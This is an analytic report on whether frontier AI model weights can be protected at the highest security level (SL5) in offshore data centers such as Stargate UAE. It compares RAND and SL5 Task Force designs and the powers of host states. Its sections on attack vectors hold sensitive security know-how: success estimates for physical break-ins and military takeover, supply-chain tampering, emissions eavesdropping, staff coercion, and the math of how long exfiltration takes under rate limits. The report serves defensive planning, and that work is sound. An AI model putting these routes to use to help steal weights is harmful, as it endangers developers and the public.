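# Whether Top Security Levels for Frontier AI Weights Are Attainable at Offshore Data Centers

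## Security levels for model weights, and why frontier computing is moving abroad

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, take up terabytes of storage. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model, and a data center has to store the weights of any model it runs.

Developers of frontier models are now placing large data centers abroad, especially in the Persian Gulf, where electricity is easier to get. The model weights are then stored where a foreign state controls entry, utilities, customs and the police. It is an open question whether these data centers could meet Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest published security level for weights, which requires withstanding a top-priority theft operation by the most capable states.

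The host state is the country where the data center is located. The home country is where the model's developer has its headquarters, usually the United States. An offshore site is any data center outside the home country.

### What a thief gains

The levels come from RAND (2024), a study in which the American research organization RAND examined how AI companies could protect weights from theft. RAND prioritized the weights over source code or training data because they are the product of the computing, data, and improved training methods that make a frontier model expensive. Total training costs reportedly came to $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A competitor would need all of these inputs to reproduce the model, but a thief needs only its architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together) and computers to run it on. The thief may be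 able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimated that running the model would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

The large size of model weights helps defenders, since terabytes are harder to smuggle out over a network than a page of code. It helps less against someone who can enter the building, because a few terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive.

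A developer cannot disable stolen model weights the way it can change a stolen password. The copy keeps working wherever it is, and the theft may go unnoticed because the developer still has the original. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently, citing press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk on data centers and weights, pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training a developer adds before release, and that the developer loses all control over who uses the model and for what.

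Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of engineers and security staff from AI companies, government and data center operators that is working out how to reach the top security level. In the group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) consider a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. The main reason a leading state would badly want the weights, they write, is that a model that can do AI research helps to build its successor, so a state that copied it would share in the faster progress as well as having the model. Other states would also have reason to stop a rival from getting there, so the draft covers sabotage as well as theft, while RAND's levels cover only theft.

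### The five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks by the resources behind them into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5. Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | What the system can do | Who the attackers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Likely thwart amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
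| SL2 | OC2 | Likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, of moderate effort or without a specific target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | OC3 | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies and the top cyber nations, which can run such operations more than 100 times a year |
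| SL5 | OC5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" that the institutions with the strongest cyber capabilities mount | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give priority |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 depends less on who the attacker is than on how much it wants the weights. The same agency can mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, and a company can't choose which kind it faces. RAND illustrates the volume of routine operations with a Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

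Thiergart and colleagues describe the Task Force's top class as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years on the job with a budget of up to $1 billion and use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. That budget is larger than the alleged $400 million to $800 million that RAND reports for North Korea's entire cyber program. It is also more than ten times the reported cost of training GPT-4, so it makes sense only for stealing models worth far more than they cost to train, which is the Task Force's premise. A state may need to spend much less than the full amount, though. RAND notes that the big intelligence services reuse tools and footholds across many operations, so one more theft can cost far less than building the capability.

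RAND deliberately defines SL5 in weaker terms than the levels below it. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart "most" of its attackers. A site could therefore meet the SL5 definition and still lose its weights to an unusually good operation. Nobody in this literature uses SL5 to mean impossible to breach, so an offshore site does not necessarily fall short of it just because some state could get in if it tried hard enough.

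The experts RAND consulted on the levels disagreed widely about the top two. Some said the measures listed for SL3 would already hold off every attacker. Others said no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation, and if they are right, the data center's location hardly matters.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Someone who says that SL5 is unattainable abroad may mean that no site anywhere can reach it, that offshore sites in particular cannot, or that nobody could tell whether an offshore site had reached it. Each claim requires different evidence.

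RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Several of the measures on RAND's list still needed development, and putting all of them in place would probably require help from the national security agencies. The Task Force thinks SL5 is feasible in 2028 or 2029 if work starts now. Until then, data centers in Abu Dhabi and Texas will both fall short, so missing SL5 is not evidence against Abu Dhabi in particular. The fair comparison for an offshore site is a domestic site with the same date and budget. Only the additional security gap created by the host state's powers counts against building abroad.

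Verifying a data center's security level is hard in any country. RAND called judging which real systems meet which level "challenging and even controversial," and said its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer that claims SL5 can show which protections it has installed, but it cannot show that no one has stolen its weights. Most intrusions by advanced state groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the top-tier attacks they knew of had never become public.

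Three technical terms matter for sites that the developer does not fully control. Confidential computing processes data inside hardware that keeps it encrypted and inaccessible to the machine's operator. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip that proves to a remote party which hardware and software are running. A side channel leaks information through physical effects such as power draw, timing or radio emissions. RAND includes confidential computing in its measures for SL4. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was the next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

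### Where developers stand

As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, no AI developer has reached SL5. The most useful public estimate is an informal one Thiergart gave in May 2025. She judged that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving well into SL3, that a few very advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that no company states its level publicly. She also said that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their own laptops, and that a Google engineer had taken more than 500 documents on chip design.

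That is one person's judgment, and it is now a year and a half old. She was well placed to make it because her group includes security staff from the laboratories, but the companies may have reached higher levels since. In the same talk, she said the industry was not on track even to have SL5 available as an option, and guessed that the effort had started about three years late.

In its March 2026 draft, the Task Force sets the clearest target, which is for laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft does not bind any company to this goal. The acknowledgments list Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

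In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues concentrated on requirements with long lead times, such as facility construction and hardware purchases, because nobody can add these at short notice. A data center that breaks ground in 2025 or 2026 may well still be running in 2029, and its designers have already made some of the choices that limit the security level it can reach.

### Why build abroad

Electricity is the main reason. In the United States, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for a connection to the grid, and a new AI campus can wait for years. The United Arab Emirates does not have that much power lying idle either. Its data centers used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, some 2 percent of national consumption, and a single gigawatt of AI computing at full load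 would need almost three times as much. What the country offers is speed. State-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together, and they are already building a 1-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centers, along with a solar and battery project that should deliver another gigawatt around the clock from 2027. (The same arrangement puts the supply of any data center there in the hands of the host state.)

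Permitting and local opposition are growing obstacles to building data centers in the United States. About three-quarters of voters in the November 2026 elections opposed a new data center in their community, according to an Associated Press poll reported in WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. Voters backed limits on data centers in 53 of the 54 local measures decided by November 20, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Some of those votes blocked specific projects.

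The Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals* describes OpenAI and Anthropic turning to Middle Eastern investors, and cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was in talks with several Emirati funds to anchor a $30 billion round. A developer that depends on a country's investors for its next round has a reason to build there besides access to electricity, and perhaps a reason not to press its hosts too hard on security.

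### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, a computing cluster near Abu Dhabi, reflects all of these motives except the one involving American neighbors. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it in May 2025 as a 1-gigawatt site within a planned 5-gigawatt campus, the largest such deployment outside the United States. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* said that the company expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026 and that the UAE would in turn invest in Stargate sites in the United States.

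G42, an Emirati AI firm, is building the 1-gigawatt cluster. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts the cost at $30 billion and reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. It also cites Oracle chairman Larry Ellison as saying that the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the world's most advanced AI models. If he meant models running at the cluster, it will hold frontier weights.

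Construction progress is harder to establish. In December 2025, the head of the Emirati state investor Mubadala said that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Builders had by then poured more than 100,000 cubic meters of concrete, three months before the Task Force published its draft standard. The phase seems to have missed its third-quarter date. In October, *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, in the Colombian newspaper El Colombiano, described it as almost finished, and later that month The National found it unclear how far the work had got. By early December 2026, no announcement had been found that the 200 megawatts were running. The rest of the campus is still only planned, and after Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers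 in March, the UAE is likely to spread it over several sites.

The US government decides how many advanced chips offshore data centers can get, and it has been allowing more. In 2025 it authorized the UAE and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 each, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). In July 2026 it allowed the UAE to buy them in bulk, according to *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) from the Russian trade site ServerNews, which cites the Journal.

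President Trump then appeared to turn against offshore data centers. On November 20, 2026, he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build them. WFTV reported that he had not yet told his staff. He gave no rate, timetable or legal basis, and IBTimes UK pointed out that the power to tax belongs to Congress. Three days later the government announced that it had approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centers there. Because these are the kind of data centers he had just threatened to tax, the threat is weak evidence of where policy is going.

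Construction in the Gulf could continue even if the tax were imposed. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* suggests that the tax could speed up home-grown AI development in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. American developers might then rent capacity from local owners, which would give them less control over the data centers than if they had built them themselves.

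## What published designs for the highest security level assume about the site

Anyone planning an SL5 data center has three published designs to work from. RAND's 2024 study sets a benchmark for each security level, listing the measures RAND thought a system at that level would need at a minimum. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues turns the top level into requirements for buildings, purchases and staff. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is a design for a facility that only does inference, running models trained elsewhere.

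All three designs deal mainly with rooms, cables, chips and staff. They say little about the host country, although several of their requirements depend on it. For example, an alarm is useful only if someone responds to it, and at an offshore site the responders may be the host country's police.

### What the designs are for

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach, but in 2026 it wrote that SL5 inference sites "can be implemented today using proven technologies." Much of the difference probably comes from how little the 2026 facility is meant to do. It has few outside connections, its software stays fixed, and hardly anyone may enter. RAND accepts that these limits make it unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND also urges others to begin detailed design and prototyping, so "today" seems to refer to the components rather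 than a finished building.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts. Data diodes, devices that physically let data through in only one direction, control what passes between the parts. For the most critical components, engineers prove mathematically that each component's design meets its specification.

The 2026 claim fits with a more pessimistic one in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. In it, researchers who wrote RAND's 2024 study said that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against top-priority operations by the most capable states. A site that makes much less use of the AI may still be able to defend it against such operations.

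Thiergart and colleagues describe a different kind of site, the internal network of an AI laboratory. Their SL5 Network is air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. Staff can develop, train and use models on it, but no part of it is open to the public. Oracle's chairman described Stargate UAE as serving AI models to a whole country's agencies and companies, and a cluster that did so could not be part of the SL5 Network. However, the developer decides which models are dangerous or valuable enough to need SL5, so it could run weaker models abroad under looser rules and keep the strongest at home.

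### Moving weights in and out

Within the SL5 Network, the machines that read the weights directly sit in separate, isolated networks called Weight Enclaves. Only software that the developer has tested and signed may run there. Each enclave must fit in one building. A developer may have several enclaves in different places but may not link them by network, so any transfer above the outbound data limit must be made on encrypted drives.

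Under this rule, a developer that trains a model in Texas and wants to run it in an enclave in Abu Dhabi has to ship the weights there on a drive, which goes through the host country's customs. Officials could hold, copy or swap the drive. A copy is useless without the key, so the shipment's security depends on how the developer sends the key and whether it can trust the machine that decrypts the weights.

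The outbound limit uses hardware, such as a cable with very low capacity, to cap how fast data can leave, so that even an undetected intruder cannot take the weights quickly. Under the draft standard, developers set the limit themselves, according to the size of the model and the expected attacker. RAND suggests in its SL4 benchmark, which the SL5 benchmark includes, that all connections together should carry out no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size in a year, though it wants more research on the threshold.

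A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so sending it out at a limit of 1 megabit per second would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. That limit is probably too high to stop the best attackers, since Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or even years, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report based on input from 21 security experts.

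RAND's 5 percent would allow 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second, so a full copy would take 20 years. But a thief doesn't need a full copy, because a model still works fairly well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, and a fraction of the weights may be enough for some architectures. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory. This would cut the 93 days to about nine and the 20 years to two.

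A tight limit also restricts legitimate use. At four or five bytes of text per token, 13 kilobits per second carries roughly 320 to 400 tokens a second for the whole building, enough for only a few users at a time. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before answers leave the enclave. They also acknowledge that a rate limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and a commercial site with millions of customers would not meet that condition. RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would barely affect normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it.

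Limits on the network connection do not stop someone who carries out the machines. RAND's list of 38 ways to get at weights includes armed break-ins and military takeover, and a host state could send soldiers into the building. The weights would then depend on whatever protection the hardware itself provides.

### The room and the land around it

Thiergart and colleagues put every machine on the SL5 Network, and every desk with access to it, in rooms they call Red Zones. These rooms follow the relevant parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on rooms for the most sensitive classified material. The directive's technical specifications have separate rules for building abroad. Each room's walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell that muffles sound. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and pipes and power lines must not leave gaps in the shell.

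The rooms also need protection against TEMPEST attacks, in which a spy reads information from the emissions of electronic equipment. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and dedicated power equipment stops anyone from inferring what the machines are doing from their electricity use. Racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes similar measures, plus random noise and time delays to mask what leaks out.

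A developer can build such a room in any country where it can trust the builders and the materials, but controlling the land around it is harder. The draft standard calls for several layers of security around each Red Zone, which may include fences, access controls at the building and patrolled or otherwise controlled areas, so that guards notice an intruder before he reaches the wall. It asks developers to consider these layers when choosing a site. It also requires hardened, alarmed conduits for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even encrypted traffic going only to the next building. Both requirements assume that the developer controls the land around and between its buildings. On a campus that a local company owns and shares among several tenants, the developer would have to negotiate for that control.

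The draft leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems shared between Red Zones, and which TEMPEST zone category a Red Zone should fall under.

Renting makes high security even harder to reach. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet even SL4, although a more specialized service might. At the very least, the developer's machines would need their own room. From SL4 upward, RAND also wants AI companies to vet their investors, which could be awkward for a developer raising money from the state that hosts its data center.

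### Guards, staff and alarms

RAND's benchmarks add physical security measures at each level. From SL3, every path from a public space to the machines needs at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards check the premises for intruders frequently, such as every hour, and search for unauthorized devices about once a month. The guards must be provided by the developer or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner. SL4 requires more guards and bans devices near the machines, and at SL5 nobody may enter without supervision.

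Where a local company owns the site, the rule about guards means the developer would have to bring in its own instead of following the ordinary practice of having the owner include security in the rent. The host country's law would determine whether those guards may carry weapons or detain anyone, and the host government could put pressure on a security firm that it licenses.

Under the draft standard, only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including equipment vendors, needs a constant escort. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that lets in one authorized person at a time.

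*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, notes that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Under these rules, each repair inside a Red Zone would take two cleared people or an escort. The operator of a large site would therefore need many people with the top clearance, or would have to leave broken machines switched off for long periods. Offshore, the developer would have to fly those people in and rotate them, or recruit locally.

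Vetting is a weak point of the design even at a domestic site. Staff fill in a disclosure form modeled on the US government's clearance questionnaire, and for the two highest tiers the developer also interviews applicants and their references. It rescreens the top tier every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough against the attackers they consider, and suggest that the government may have to help. For local recruits abroad, the host state may hold the most useful records and employ the officials who could confirm them.

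The draft lists the screening of non-US citizens and staff in international offices as an open question. It also leaves open whether employers can monitor their staff closely enough in California and Illinois, where privacy laws are strict. It therefore acknowledges that local law can limit an insider threat program, but discusses the problem only for American states.

The alarm response times come from ICD 705, which requires responders to arrive within 5 minutes where protected material is accessible in the room, and within 15 minutes where staff lock it in approved containers before they leave. A data center that runs around the clock looks more like the first case. Responders would have to be on the site or very close to it to arrive within 5 minutes.

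The draft doesn't specify who they are. At home, a developer's guards can hold off an intruder until the police arrive, and the police have no interest in the theft succeeding. At an offshore site, the police work for the host state, which may be protecting the intruder or may have sent him. The same problem affects RAND's requirement, starting at SL2, that companies report severe breaches to law enforcement. In Abu Dhabi, that would mean telling the Emirati police, unless the developer reported only to Washington.

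### What each requirement assumes about the host

The table combines the main requirements from RAND's 2024 benchmarks and the draft standard. The second and third columns are inferences from those requirements, because neither document discusses a host state in these terms.

| Requirement | What it assumes | What changes at an offshore site |
|---|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | The developer decides which cables enter | Little changes inside the building, but new models arrive through the host's customs |
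| Hardware cap on outbound data | The thief has to use the network | The cap works equally well against hackers, but does nothing against people who remove machines |
| Each Weight Enclave in a single building | The building stays under the developer's control | Whoever seizes the building gets all the machines in the enclave |
| Sealed and shielded rooms | Honest builders and untampered materials | The host controls building permits, work visas and customs |
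| Security layers around the building; alarmed conduits between buildings | The developer controls the surrounding land | The host or a local company may own it |
| Guards that the building owner does not supply | The developer is free to choose them | The host decides who may work as a guard and what powers guards have |
| Two vetted people present, everyone else escorted | Reliable records, and staff whom no state can pressure | The host holds the records of its own citizens and has power over them and their families |
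| Alarm response in 5 or 15 minutes | Responders who want to stop the thief | Backup comes from the host's police or army |
| Reports of severe breaches to law enforcement | Police who are not involved | The police may belong to the state that carried out the theft |
| Vetted investors | The developer can turn an investor down | The host's own funds may be among the investors |

Requirements that the developer builds into its equipment are the easiest to maintain abroad. A host state cannot speed up a slow cable inside a locked rack or reduce the shielding without first getting into the room. Requirements for what happens around the room and after an alarm are the hardest to maintain.

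One of RAND's main defenses against the unexpected is to have several independent layers of security, each meant to hold even if all the others fail. SL3 calls for two such layers, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight, because top attackers may know of weaknesses that nobody else has discovered. An offshore site weakens this defense because the host government could at once undermine fences, guards, staff vetting and police backup, which may look like four separate layers. To have eight layers that protect against the host, a developer would need to build most of them from its own hardware and staff.

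### What the documents contain on foreign sites

Thiergart and colleagues do not say whether an SL5 site may be abroad. Their network may include several distant facilities if each meets all the requirements, and the draft does not limit these to the United States. It has no rules about what a host government may do, who has legal authority over a site or how to choose a country. Apart from the open question about international offices, the closest it comes is a passage from the general NIST security catalogue it builds on, which recommends checking suppliers for foreign ownership, control or influence. A state-backed company that builds and runs the data center might well count as such a supplier, but the draft does not apply the passage to that case.

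RAND's summary of its 2026 design contains nothing about where the facilities should be. The recommended uses, national security and emergency response, suggest that RAND mainly had in mind sites controlled by the government that relies on them.

Of the published designs, RAND's 2024 study is the clearest about the host state. Its analysis of state attackers mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. RAND warns that companies based in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for operations on their own soil "will have a significantly harder time securing their weights" than the study implies. The warning is about where a company is based, but the same reasoning applies to where a data center is located. RAND did not work out how much harder it would be, or which of its measures would need to change. The warning depends on the particular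 state's record, so it does not apply equally to every host.

The IFP essay assumes an even closer link to the home country. It proposes that the US government own the SL5 facilities and that private partners help operate them, as they do at the national laboratories. The Defense Department would handle physical security, and intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence. Every three months, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test the defenses with real attacks, including physical break-ins. To do this abroad, the US would need the host's permission for American forces to guard the site and for American spies to break into it, or would have to go ahead without telling the host.

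The other documents do not address location, which is weak evidence for either side. They may assume that the same rules would work anywhere, or they may have been written with American sites in mind. But a developer cannot cite any of these designs as proof that a data center in the Gulf would reach SL5, because none specifies who would respond to an alarm there.

### Domestic sites fall short too

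American data centers do not meet these designs either. IAPS concluded that AI data centers as a whole are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. The following problems exist in Virginia as much as in Abu Dhabi. Current AI hardware is probably poorly protected against side-channel attacks, and independent researchers have trouble testing it because the designs are secret. Many data centers depend on Chinese components, which an attacker could tamper with before installation. Weights could also leave through the separate network that operators use to manage the machines, so a rate limit on the main connection would not be enough.

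IAPS also reported that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues has since begun to fill that gap, but covers only requirements with long lead times.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models. Those standards were written for other kinds of computing. They rely heavily on inspecting traffic as it enters and leaves, but most traffic in a training cluster moves between machines inside it. They also give too little protection to checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, even though stealing a checkpoint amounts to stealing the model. Outside classified settings, they rarely call for enough protection against leaking emissions, so an American operator could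 meet all the usual standards without having a shielded room.

FAI considered only the simplest case, a data center with one owner and one user, and warned that the problems multiply with other forms of ownership. Most of the Gulf projects involve a local builder, a local owner or several foreign partners, so they probably have gaps that FAI did not list.

These analyses compare standards and designs on paper, and none is an inspection of a working site. They also don't show that location makes no difference. IAPS expected data centers outside the West to be "especially vulnerable to attacks." A developer in Virginia can fix many of the problems with money, time and help from its own government, but in Abu Dhabi it would also need the host country's cooperation on the land, the guards and the police response.

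Official American guidance does not yet help much in securing the parts of a data center that a host state can influence most. NIST's draft by Guo and Tomlinson, published in July 2026 and open for comment until late September, covers the computing environment, including the option of rate-limited gateways for high-security sites. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a separate NIST effort. This gap affects data centers in the United States as well as those offshore.

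## How the threat changes when another state governs the site

A foreign state that wants to steal weights has to bring agents across a border under false names, and the local police may catch them. A host state doesn't face this risk because it runs the local police. RAND warned that its estimates of the threat might be too low for several reasons, including that states may act on their own soil.

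Critics of offshore sites could draw two conclusions from this warning. The moderate one is that a host state needs fewer resources to steal weights than a foreign state does, so the same protection costs more abroad. The stronger one is that no data center can be protected from the state that governs its site, which would make SL5 abroad impossible. Both depend on which attacks become easier, who would carry them out and what might restrain the attackers.

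### Which attacks become cheaper for a host

RAND asked experts to score 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. The experts assumed the target was an average technology company with only SL1 defenses, plus any specific defense that the attack is meant to defeat. An operation counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if it didn't reach them. The scores therefore don't measure the chance of a theft from an SL5 site, but they can be used to compare attacks and attackers.

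Seven of RAND's 38 attack vectors involve physical access. The table converts their scores into chances of success for a routine operation by a leading state (OC4) and for a top-priority one (OC5). The last column is an inference, because RAND did not score host states separately.

| Physical attack | OC4 | OC5 | What changes if the attacker is the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to sensitive systems | 40–60% | 60–80% | Inspectors and emergency crews have lawful reasons to enter |
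| Leaving infected devices, such as USB drives, near the site | 60–80% | 60–80% | Very little, since anyone can drop a drive in a parking lot |
| Access to staff devices elsewhere | 60–80% | Over 80% | Border officers can search laptops, and spies can get into hotel rooms |
| Defeating cameras, alarms and digital locks | 40–60% | Over 80% | The host can lean on local installers for plans and passwords |
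| Breaking into protected hardware | 20–40% | 40–60% | More time with the machine, but no more skill |
| Armed break-in | 20–40% | 60–80% | No agents to smuggle out, and the police can arrive late |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | 20–40% | The soldiers are already in the country |

Military takeover has the lowest scores because the experts scored the attacker's willingness as well as its ability. RAND considers a takeover "not too difficult" for a state, since its troops train for much harder targets, but expects it to have severe consequences for the attacker, including serious retaliation. A host state would face milder consequences because sending troops into a building on its own territory is not an invasion. RAND's only example of soldiers seizing data centers is domestic. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent armed soldiers to break into data centers across the country,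 and when employees resisted, the soldiers held them at gunpoint.

An armed break-in is also less risky for the host government than for another foreign state. Another state runs the risk that local police will arrest its agents and trace them back to it, because highly trained agents are hard to disown. The host can make sure nobody arrests its own agents. Even in the United States, ordinary criminals risk arrest to rob data centers. RAND cites robbers who incapacitated a guard at a Chicago data facility and left with servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years.

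By a rough count, ten of the other 31 vectors also become easier for a host government. It can tap the phone and data lines, measure a building's emissions from the land next door, slip altered parts into deliveries, or recruit a vendor's staff. It can also put its own people forward for jobs, jail an employee or threaten his family, use an investment to demand access, or order the company to cooperate. RAND illustrates ordered access with an American case, an FBI tool called Carnivore that monitored internet traffic with court approval around 2000. The remaining 21 vectors mostly concern software flaws, passwords, cryptography and manipulation of the model itself, where a host has no special advantage.

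The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely in the categories where a host state gains most: physical access, supply chains, human intelligence, and wiretaps and emissions. They also agreed less about state attackers than about criminals. Their scores are therefore least reliable for the attacks that matter most at an offshore site, and neither side can prove much with them.

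A top-priority operation would combine many of these methods. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes hackers probing the network while spymasters recruit staff, logistics teams tamper with hardware and specialists study the building's power use and emissions. The attackers resort to a physical attack only if everything else fails. That order makes sense for a state attacking a site abroad, because a raid is the riskiest step. A host state can start with physical access, for example through a fire inspection, and leave the difficult hacking for later.

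### When the host wants the weights for itself

A host government that buys access to a model uses it on the developer's terms. The developer can refuse requests, watch how the model is used and end the contract. If the host had a copy of the weights, it would be free of those terms and could also trade the copy to another government.

A Gulf state could get some of the benefits of stealing weights in other ways. Konstantin Pilz, then a researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, described several to the AI news site Transformer in late 2024. He worried that Middle Eastern countries could help China by smuggling chips there, renting computing time to Chinese users, or training models and sending them over. These options would also anger Washington, but they are technically much easier than stealing weights from a guarded enclave. A state that already owns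 many chips has less need to steal, although its own models would probably be weaker than the ones it hosts.

The UAE can hire foreign hackers with skills it lacks at home. Reuters reported in 2019 that the country had recruited more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives for a secret hacking unit called Project Raven. The unit spied on other governments, militants and critics of the monarchy, and used a tool called Karma to break into iPhones. One target was Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist whom the UAE later imprisoned. In 2021, three of the former operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle American criminal charges over their work in the UAE.

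Project Raven closely fits RAND's warning, since the UAE government ran the hacking operation partly against people on its own soil. It is weaker evidence that the UAE could steal weights, because breaking into a phone is very different from extracting a key from a protected chip. The hackers also worked years ago, with help that American prosecutors have since made riskier to provide. The case does show that the UAE could do more than its own technical level suggests, because it can hire outsiders. Another concern is that the national security adviser controls G42, so the builder of Stargate UAE and the country's security services answer to the same man.

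The UAE is probably not one of the few states that can mount an OC5 operation. RAND assumes that each class of attacker can do everything the classes below it can, but a host state does not fit this ordering. Because the building is in its jurisdiction, a host with a middling intelligence service may be able to do things that a much better foreign service cannot, such as keeping a stolen server for a year without anyone being able to recover it. A developer that tests its site only against the best foreign hackers could pass and still lose its weights to a less skilled host.

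### When another state works through the host

For SL5, the most worrying thief is a state such as China, which has first-rate hackers and a strong interest in American models. At an offshore site, it could use the host country's officials, local contractors or neighboring companies. The host government might approve of the theft, ignore it or not know about it.

Intelligence services have long used companies in other countries this way. RAND notes that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read classified messages from dozens of countries for decades. It also cites a Yahoo News account of Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program, in which the attackers reportedly hacked five vendors and then set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant with a USB drive. Iran was trying hard to protect Natanz, so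 a foreign service can get a contractor into a site without the host government's help. In London, thieves posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke loggers at the Sumitomo Mitsui bank.

*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) identifies shared buildings as the easiest route for spies. Sara Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Tal Feldman built AI tools for federal agencies. They focus on colocation, in which several companies rent racks in one facility and share its power, cooling and network connections. Colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of its computing capacity. American companies are looking for space in Southeast Asia, where Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are also expanding. Vacancies are near zero, so tenants take whatever space they can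 get, and landlords rarely disclose who else is renting.

At a shared offshore site, an American developer could be training a model inches from the servers of a Chinese company that has to obey China's intelligence laws. A tenant or repair technician with regular access could plant a listening device nearby or swap in an altered part. Short-term local contractors often do routine repairs, and keycard doors and cameras would not reliably stop them from tampering. A flaw in shared software or cooling controls might also let one tenant see into another's systems. Shah and Feldman acknowledge that tampering can happen anywhere, but think it is much easier abroad, where American regulators have no jurisdiction.

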